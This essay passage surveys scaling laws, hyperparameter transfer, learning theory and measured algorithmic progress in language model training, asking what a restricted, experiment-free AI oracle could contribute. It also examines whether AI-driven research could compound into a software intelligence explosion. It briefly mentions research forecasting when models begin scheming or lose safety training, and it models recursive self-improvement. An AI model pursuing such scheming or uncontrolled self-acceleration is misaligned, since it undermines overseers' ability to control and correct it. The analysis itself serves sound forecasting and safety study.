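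The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from the model's limited size and 0.13 from its limited training text. For Chinchilla it predicts 1.97, with about 0.08 from each. A run that balanced model size and training text would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The gain grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 3.7 for the compute levels of 2023.

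The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers now choose to train on far more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run once trained. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens gets 100 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a balanced run could reach the same loss with 21 per cent less training compute, but the model would be about twice as large and would need about twice as much compute for every answer.

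### How the earlier rule went wrong

Gopher's developers were following the best evidence of the time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, for a compute budget *C*, the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.73 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.27. Under their rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute should use 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the text, whereas equal growth would mean about 32 times as much of each. Developers built larger and larger models and kept training them on around 300 billion tokens. One model with 530 billion parameters was trained on only about half a token per parameter.

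Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used over 900 training runs to find out why the two rules disagreed. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, which gave a raw exponent of 0.88 before a later adjustment to 0.73, and then changed one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Exponent of *C* for the number of parameters |
| --- | --- |
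| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. During the warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest models needed for their whole training, so small models seemed to need more text than they did. The way the learning rate falls later in a run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, turned out to matter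 little.

A restricted oracle could have caught the first of these mistakes, because counting a program's operations is a mathematical question. That mistake alone accounts for over a third of the change from 0.84 to 0.50. Without training results, the oracle could not have determined how long a warm-up a small network needs or which settings suit it.

The oracle could also have done the 2024 correction, since Besiroglu and colleagues found better constants for existing data without training new models. Someone with 400 measured losses could have asked for the best fit and the best allocation. The useful part of the answer, "about 20 tokens per parameter", is short enough to fit within almost any output limit. But the oracle would still have needed the measured losses, which took 400 training runs to produce.

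Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results for simpler settings that suggest the exponents α and β are both one half. These values happen to give the right rule for growth, because the rule depends only on their ratio. But they don't determine the figure of 20, which also depends on *A* and *B*, and using them overestimates how much extra compute reduces the loss. Ten times the compute would cut the avoidable part of the loss by 44 per cent with both exponents at one half, but by 34 per cent with the corrected constants.

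The constants also change with the data and the training method. Besiroglu and colleagues mention evidence that better text requires fewer tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about the formula, the training and the fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes changing the formula itself to combine features of both laws. On one large set of runs, the new formula's error when predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two were almost equally inaccurate at the farthest range tested. An oracle could search for better formulas, but only more training could show which of them holds at the next scale.

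### Settings that carry over from small models

Trial and error is a practical way to choose a learning rate for a small model, but it takes far too much compute for a large one. A branch of theory explains why the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

A model's width is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. In a layer of width *n*, each output is a sum of *n* products of a parameter and an input. Suppose every input is about 1 in size. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and starting values of around 1/√*n* keep the sum near 1. During training, Adam moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate *η*, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step can change the output by about *nη*. With *η* = 0.001, this is 0.26 for a width of 256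 and 4.1 for a width of 4,096, so a learning rate that works for the narrow model can ruin the wide one.

The remedy is to make the learning rate of these layers proportional to 1/*n*, so in the wider model they get a sixteenth of the narrow model's rate. But the layer that looks up a list of numbers for each incoming token doesn't sum across the width, so its rate should stay the same. If a developer applies one lowered rate to the whole model, that layer hardly learns.

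Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a full set of such rules for starting values and learning rates. Its inventors derived it by studying how a network behaves as its width goes to infinity and finding the rules that let every layer keep learning at a useful speed in that limit. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this into a practical method in which developers set up the large model according to μP, tune a narrow version of it, and copy the tuned settings to the large model.

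In the largest test, the narrow version had 40 million parameters and the target was a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion, 168 times as many. All the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the target once. The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison was imperfect because the baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model had to use 32-bit numbers after training kept failing with 16-bit ones. In a cleaner comparison, settings from a model with 13 million parameters lowered the loss of BERT-large, which has 350 million, from 1.731 to 1.683.

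The original method does not transfer every setting. *Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay among the exceptions, although the Muon tests by Qiu and colleagues showed that weight decay matters too. At first, only experiments supported transferring settings between models of different depths.

μP is probably the best example of abstract theory that changed how people train models. The limit of infinite width is a mathematical object, and an oracle could have worked out the rules from a description of the network. However, the theory does not explain why the method works as well as it does on real models. A narrow model is useful for tuning only if its best settings have already stopped changing with width while its loss is still improving. If the loss had settled too, nobody would need the large model. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle, and experiments had to show that such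 widths exist. Fortunately, small models are enough for most of those experiments.

### The record against theory

Neither scaling laws nor μP came from the classical core of learning theory, which proves bounds on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For large networks these bounds are often too loose to be useful. The Occam bound, in the version for models that make some errors, limits the gap in error rate to about

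√(*n* ln 2 / 2*m*)

for a program of *n* bits and *m* examples. Chinchilla's parameters take up 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Even if every one of its 1.4 trillion tokens counted as an independent example, the bound would allow a gap of 53 percentage points. For Gopher it allows 227 points, which is no restriction at all, since an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The real gap was close to zero for both models, because they saw most of their text only once and so were nearly always predicting something new.

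A developer who followed these bounds would make models much smaller or collect far more text than necessary. The bounds are correct but loose because they cover every program of a given length, including ones that training would never produce. Tighter bounds have to use facts about how networks learn and what human text is like, which are mostly unknown.

The transformer, the biggest improvement in language models of the past decade, also owes little to theory. Nearly all current language models use this design, which came out of experiments on machine translation at Google in 2017. No theorem had predicted that it would beat the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they could explain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

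Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are among the most optimistic researchers about theory, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they concede that it plays little part in daily practice. People found most training methods by trial and error, and it is still unclear why some optimisers, including Adam and Muon, work better than others.

### What newer theories predict

Simon and colleagues argue that a kind of theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, and that it is closer to physics than to classical learning theory. It aims to predict averages, such as the loss, for networks and data used in practice, and researchers test it by experiment.

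Some of its predictions are about how training proceeds. In the earlier example of a bowl with a greatest curvature of 100, gradient descent became unstable once the learning rate passed 2/100. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the curvature rises during training until it reaches 2/*η* and then stays close to that value. Theorists can't yet fully explain why the curvature rises, but they can explain why it stops there, and their equations now closely match the path of such runs. The theory also doesn't fully cover training on small batches with optimisers like Adam, which is how language models are trained.

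Another result is a rule for adjusting the learning rate when developers increase the batch size, the number of tokens in each training step. If the batch size doubles, the learning rate should double for simple gradient descent but grow only by a factor of √2 for optimisers like Adam. Rules like this save some tuning, but developers still need another way to choose the batch size.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious prediction so far, deriving the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more preceding tokens. With *n* preceding tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as 1/*n*^*u*. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance, which they measure as 1/*n*^*r*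 for tokens *n* apart.

In a sample of *D* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√*D*. A model can therefore learn to use links only up to the distance at which 1/*n*^*r* equals 1/√*D*, which is *n* = *D*^(1/(2*r*)). If it quickly makes good use of everything within that distance, the avoidable loss is what remains at the edge, 1/*n*^*u*. Substituting for *n* gives an avoidable loss proportional to

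1/*D*^(*u*/(2*r*)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, *u* is 0.325 and *r* is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured losses of small transformers within the margins of error, without any fitted constants.

This is a success, but a narrow one. The models used only a few dozen tokens of context effectively, while current ones handle over 100,000 and train on trillions of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to train models to measure *u*, because counting how often every long sequence occurs is infeasible. The theory predicts only the exponent, so a developer would still have to measure *B* and the whole size term before dividing a budget.

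Other evidence suggests the explanation is incomplete. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points and links. The loss still followed a scaling law when the data lacked the kind of fading correlations Cagnetta and colleagues rely on. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

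An oracle that found a way to improve an exponent would be far more valuable than one that corrected a constant. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as 1/*C*^0.18 and a new method raises the exponent to 0.20. If the two methods are equally good at some small scale, then at a million times that scale the old one would need 4.6 times as much compute to match the new one, and this factor keeps growing with scale. Cagnetta and colleagues suspect that many designs share an exponent set by language itself. But they leave open that an undiscovered design might do better, because a different type of network can learn simple artificial languages from less data than a transformer.

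Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. This may be too cautious, since they wrote it in April 2026, before AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Their picture of the field still suggests a limit on what an oracle could do. Most of the open questions they list, such as what a network's "features" are or which properties of text matter for learning, do not yet have exact statements to prove. Researchers will have to find the right statements partly by running experiments.

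### The same theory for alignment

Safety researchers want many of the same answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside research through its Alignment Project, and AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out the questions it would like theorists to study. Its main reason is that a model can do well on its training data and still act unsafely in new situations. With a good theory, developers might be able to forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour, and step in before training ends.

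Several of AISI's questions could have come from a team trying to cut training costs: what determines the exponents of scaling laws, why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and what momentum contributes to modern optimisers. A theorem that answered any of these would be just as useful to a company that only wanted a lower loss. Other questions are much less obviously useful for speeding up training, such as whether there is a provable limit on how fast fine-tuning can erase a model's safety training. Someone deciding what a restricted oracle may answer would have to judge such questions one by one, and many would be hard to classify.

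## From an answer to a tested improvement

An answer from an oracle saves no compute until somebody builds it into a training run. Developers usually do this in four stages. First, they write code that implements the idea efficiently on their chips. Then they train small models with and without it. If it helps, they repeat the comparison on larger models to see whether the benefit lasts. Finally, they adopt it for the main run, along with dozens of other choices.

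An exact speed-up can skip most of the two middle stages, because a few training steps are enough to check the code. An empirical improvement has to go through all four stages, since its benefit can be measured only by training.

### What a test costs

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with *N* parameters takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP, so a model ten times the size costs a hundred times as much. Eight H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need this long for one run:

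| Parameters | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 10.5 hours |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 44 days |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 years |

A fair comparison takes many runs, because both the old and new versions need tuning. Fifty runs would take about five hours at 100 million parameters and six years at 10 billion. A university group can therefore do the first test of an idea on small models, but only a well-funded company can do the final test on large ones.

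In principle, users could ask the oracle for the test result, because a training run with fixed code, data and random numbers is a long calculation, and its final loss is a mathematical fact. But the time hierarchy theorem shows that some long calculations have no substantial shortcut, and nobody knows an exact shortcut for training. Without one, the oracle would have to do the whole run on its own hardware. A designer who wants an oracle that cannot experiment must therefore limit its computing power as well as its subject matter.

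### Barnett's catalogue

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much testing past improvements took. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had published a lot of detail. Barnett traced both back through their earlier versions and listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in pretraining, the main training run on text before any fine-tuning.

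For each innovation, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute behind every model trained for that paper, including those trained only for comparison, and added the figures up. Barnett also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. Some examples:

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
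| Transformer | The design of nearly all current language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory that training needs among many chips | Negligible |

These are small amounts. Eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about three and a half hours.

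Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. According to Barnett, this is because they are more efficient ways of carrying out mathematically equivalent operations, so nobody had to train a model to see how they affected the loss. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO took chips equivalent to about 50 H100s, because it spreads work over many chips and so has to run on many.

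FlashAttention is also exact, but its developers trained whole models to demonstrate the speed-up, using 15 times as much compute as the transformer's inventors did. It is therefore not one of the nine, although a proof and timing tests would have established most of what those runs showed. If it is included, at least ten of the 36 are exact speed-ups.

For innovations that did take training experiments, the FLOP used in the original paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), or roughly a hundredfold in five years. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Barnett found that papers from groups with more hardware used more FLOP, so the growth may reflect people with large clusters running larger experiments rather than newer ideas being harder to test.

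Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. One hypothetical cap was the amount used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about a week. Another limited researchers to eight H100s at a time. Either cap would have allowed about half of the innovations in the catalogue. If the trends continue, however, the typical innovation of 2028 will involve 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so the same caps could block a larger share of innovations.

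The largest gap in the catalogue is failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. If a team tried 20 ideas for each success, and each trial took the same resources, the total was 20 times the figure in the catalogue. For a restricted oracle, the number of failures per success matters more than any of the published figures. Suppose that one in two of its untested suggestions worked, compared with one in 20 of people's own ideas. Its users would then need a tenth as many experiments per success.

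The catalogue also leaves out most later tests at larger scale, the earlier research that each paper built on, and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

### Small gains that don't multiply

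Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it cut the compute for a training run by 1 per cent or 90. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each one saved. They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published systems, so it didn't show which changes had produced the total.

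Gundlach and colleagues measured the parts with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an alternative and check how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they got these compute-equivalent gains:

| Change | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
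| Rotary instead of sinusoidal codes for word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. For four changes that came after the original transformer, the product was 3.55, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as a model with none. Adding the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the product to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much the newer engine contributes.

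The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Reading the gains from individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole set, both still below the products. If an oracle supplied ten separate ideas, each worth 20 per cent alone, the combined gain would probably be much less than the sixfold gain that multiplication suggests. Its users would have to test the ideas together to measure the combined gain.

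Several changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used gains of about 2-fold for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters, up to 3-fold for better data, and 1.7-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with all of these, the total gain at small scale stays below 100-fold, which is less than 1 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain.

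### Gains that grow with compute

Their explanation for most of the gap is that some gains are scale-dependent, which means that their size changes with the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each. The avoidable loss fell as 1/*C*^0.067 for LSTMs and as 1/*C*^0.093 for transformers, where *C* is the training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

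*C*^(0.093/0.067) = *C*^1.39.

Dividing by *C* gives a gain that grows as *C*^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 at the weaker of the two performance levels in the experiments and 29 at the stronger. Extending the lines gives 77 for the typical budget of a notable model in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and several hundred for 2023. This growth required developers to spend more, but not to invent anything further.

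The shift from the Kaplan rule to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text also saves more as budgets grow. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72 per cent |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16 per cent |
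| Mixture of experts and the smaller components | 2.6 | 12 per cent |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100 per cent |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because gains multiply, while their logarithms add. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the log gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small untested improvements could explain the difference.

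These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, since a 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest models in the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the lines still passed through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes dominate in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the evidence that the gains are concentrated in those changes is stronger than the evidence for their size. The figure of 3.7 for Chinchilla uses the constants printed in 2022, and the corrected constants of 2024 would make it about 2.4.

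*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, raises two further doubts. The way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. Capabilities also improved over the year before the essay appeared without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if gains depend on scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, small tests are a poor way to screen an oracle's answers. A scale-dependent improvement can look trivial, or even harmful, in a model that trains in six minutes. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts brings a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who tested only at the smaller size might discard mixture of experts. Comparing how the loss falls over several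 sizes helps, but a difference in slope is harder to measure than a difference in loss.

### Better text instead of better algorithms

What people call algorithmic progress also includes better training data. To separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss depends on which text a model has to predict and so couldn't be compared.

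At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements brought a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders were drawing on far more of the web and training separate models to predict which pages would be useful.

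The data gains may be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the recipes mattered little. Many changes to models didn't save FLOP at a given size but stopped larger runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long.

A restricted oracle could have offered little help in choosing the training text. Which web pages improve a model most is a question about human writing, and researchers answered it by training models on different selections. An oracle could design a faster method for finding duplicate pages, but it could not identify which pages were worth keeping.

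### How fast is progress now?

Estimates of the current pace range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 22,000-fold estimate for 2012–2023 | about 3 | Pretraining compute needed for the same loss |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6 | Training compute needed for the same general capability, judged from the best models of each period |
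| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 | Training compute needed to match a test score that another model has already reached |

Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* shows how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* as 0.168 from families of Llama models that shared a training recipe and differed in size. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is then *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But *k* is very uncertain, and different Llama families put the gain anywhere between 1 and 50. The formula also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

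The figures of 16 and 60 measure how quickly other models caught up with the first model to reach a given test score while using less compute. The analysis covers a series of scores and models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was nearly 60-fold. Neither summary is precise, because the rates for individual scores, listed in the full version of the analysis, range from 2 to 30,000. The analysis forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

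Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute, but could not have existed without BERT. In comments on the analysis, a critic added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how soon many groups could afford a given capability. It is much less useful for judging how quickly the leading models improve.

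Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a training run falls about tenfold a year, including training after the main run, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. A run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later if the rate were threefold, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ if it were 60-fold.

Companies have better data than outsiders but rarely publish it. An exception is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling rule. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another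 Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that this figure includes training after the main run.

This is the strongest public evidence that better methods can now improve the leading models without record-breaking training runs, but it comes from a company with an interest in looking efficient. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The figure covers the training of released models, not the experiments that led to them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

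Some of the progress that Kaplan describes does not lower the pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists figures from the same release for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. An oracle that knew the best possible way to lower the pretraining loss would not have helped with that improvement.

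### Experiments run by AI agents

Testing no longer depends on people alone. In 2026, the AI system AlphaEvolve doubled Klarna's training speed by experimenting with the training recipe. It went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, an average of one every five minutes. Human engineers couldn't write and test variants at that rate, but each program still had to be run on a real computer and scored.

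Anthropic's research is a more important case, though outsiders can see less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but as much weaker at choosing goals. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently regards facts about its research as an information hazard, or at least as a trade secret.

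Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, cites METR's estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, but argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers. The dispute is over how much of the speed-up came from proposing and carrying out experiments, and how much from the chips that ran them. Agents with access to a cluster can propose experiments and run them on its chips, while a restricted oracle can only propose them.

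Data is a promising area for such agents. Patel and Han mention a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could find, since this only requires training on different selections and comparing the results. An AI system that is allowed to run experiments could therefore pursue these gains, which a restricted oracle would miss.

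### What an oracle without experiments could have supplied

Suppose a restricted oracle had been available in 2012. It could prove anything provable but had no training results to work from, and its users adopted only what it could prove. In the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the log gain, but no proof could have shown that it would beat the LSTM on human text. The 12 per cent from smaller components and mixture of experts was also empirical.

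The remaining improvement, the Chinchilla correction, rested mostly on measurements, but an oracle could have caught the miscount of operations that caused a little over a third of the error in the Kaplan rule's exponent. If the miscount caused the same share of the waste, avoiding it contributed a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 to the total factor of about 3,360.

Exact speed-ups add to this, but the totals above barely include them because researchers measure algorithmic progress in FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, saves time without saving FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard just to keep chips busy as chips get faster and clusters get larger. A company that succeeds at this seems from outside to have more compute but no better algorithms.

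As a rough guide, GPT-3's training in 2020 used about 21 per cent of its chips' peak speed, by a later Google estimate, while Llama 3's used about 40 per cent on much faster chips. That share roughly doubled, and it would probably have fallen without the exact improvements made in between. Combining the doubling with the corrected miscount gives a gain of about threefold that an oracle could have certified in advance, though the true figure could easily be twice or half that. A threefold gain is small beside several thousand, but it would still cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by about two-thirds. Exact methods like ZeRO also made possible some runs that would not otherwise have fitted on the chips, a benefit that a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

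The estimate changes greatly if the oracle can also suggest ideas that it cannot prove and its users can test them. A description of the transformer fits on a page, and its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips. It was already several times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, so users could have seen its advantage without a giant training run. With a testing budget no larger than GPT-2's, they could have confirmed about half of Barnett's innovations, and perhaps more if the oracle had kept them from testing ideas that fail. Most of the gains from model design would then have been within reach years earlier, and the main gains still missing would have been those from better text.

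## Whether the gains compound

A company that reduces the compute needed for a training run can use the savings to train a stronger oracle. After a compute-equivalent gain of 2, the same chips can train a successor that would previously have needed twice the compute. The successor is probably better at mathematics and computer science, so it may find the next factor of 2 sooner, and its own successor may be faster still. Researchers call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it keeps speeding up without new chips or extra people.

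But developers can make some improvements only once, such as removing the duplicates from a collection of text or correcting the balance between parameters and text. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each factor of 2 usually takes more work than the last. The gains compound only if the oracle improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The condition for acceleration

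Economists describe this race with a formula that Charles Jones published in 1995 as a model of innovation in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

rate of change of *A* = δ · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work.
- *R* is research effort, measured in researchers.
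- λ shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
- β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The condition for acceleration takes four steps:

1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ · *R*^λ / *A*^β.
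2. If the research team stays the same size, each doubling of *A* divides this growth rate by 2^β.
3. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When *A* doubles, the chips can run twice as many of them, so *R* doubles too. This multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
4. Together, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The next doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

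The ratio *r* is the return to research. It equals the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year and β is 1:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 6.4 |
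| Fifth | 27.6 | 5.2 |
| All five | 95 | 41 |

With a return of 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half years. With a return of 1.3, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within the first 64 months. This is impossible, so some limit missing from the formula must slow progress before then.

In this model, efficiency means how little compute it takes to run AI researchers, and more efficient training improves it only indirectly. A better kernel often makes both training and running a model more efficient. A better optimiser reduces the compute needed for training, but it reduces the compute needed to run the model only if the company uses the improvement to train a smaller model to the same standard.

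### Estimates of the return

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, which researchers made by similar methods:

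| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from this kind of evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The central estimates mostly support that conclusion, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

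These figures may be too high for a company whose chips stay fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the biggest gains grew with training budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results as a 2.5-fold yearly rise in pretraining efficiency at the largest scale but only a 1.5-fold rise at small scale. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the first rate gives a return of 1.07 and the second gives 0.47. A developer that stopped buying chips would probably have a return between the two, which makes a return above 1 less likely.

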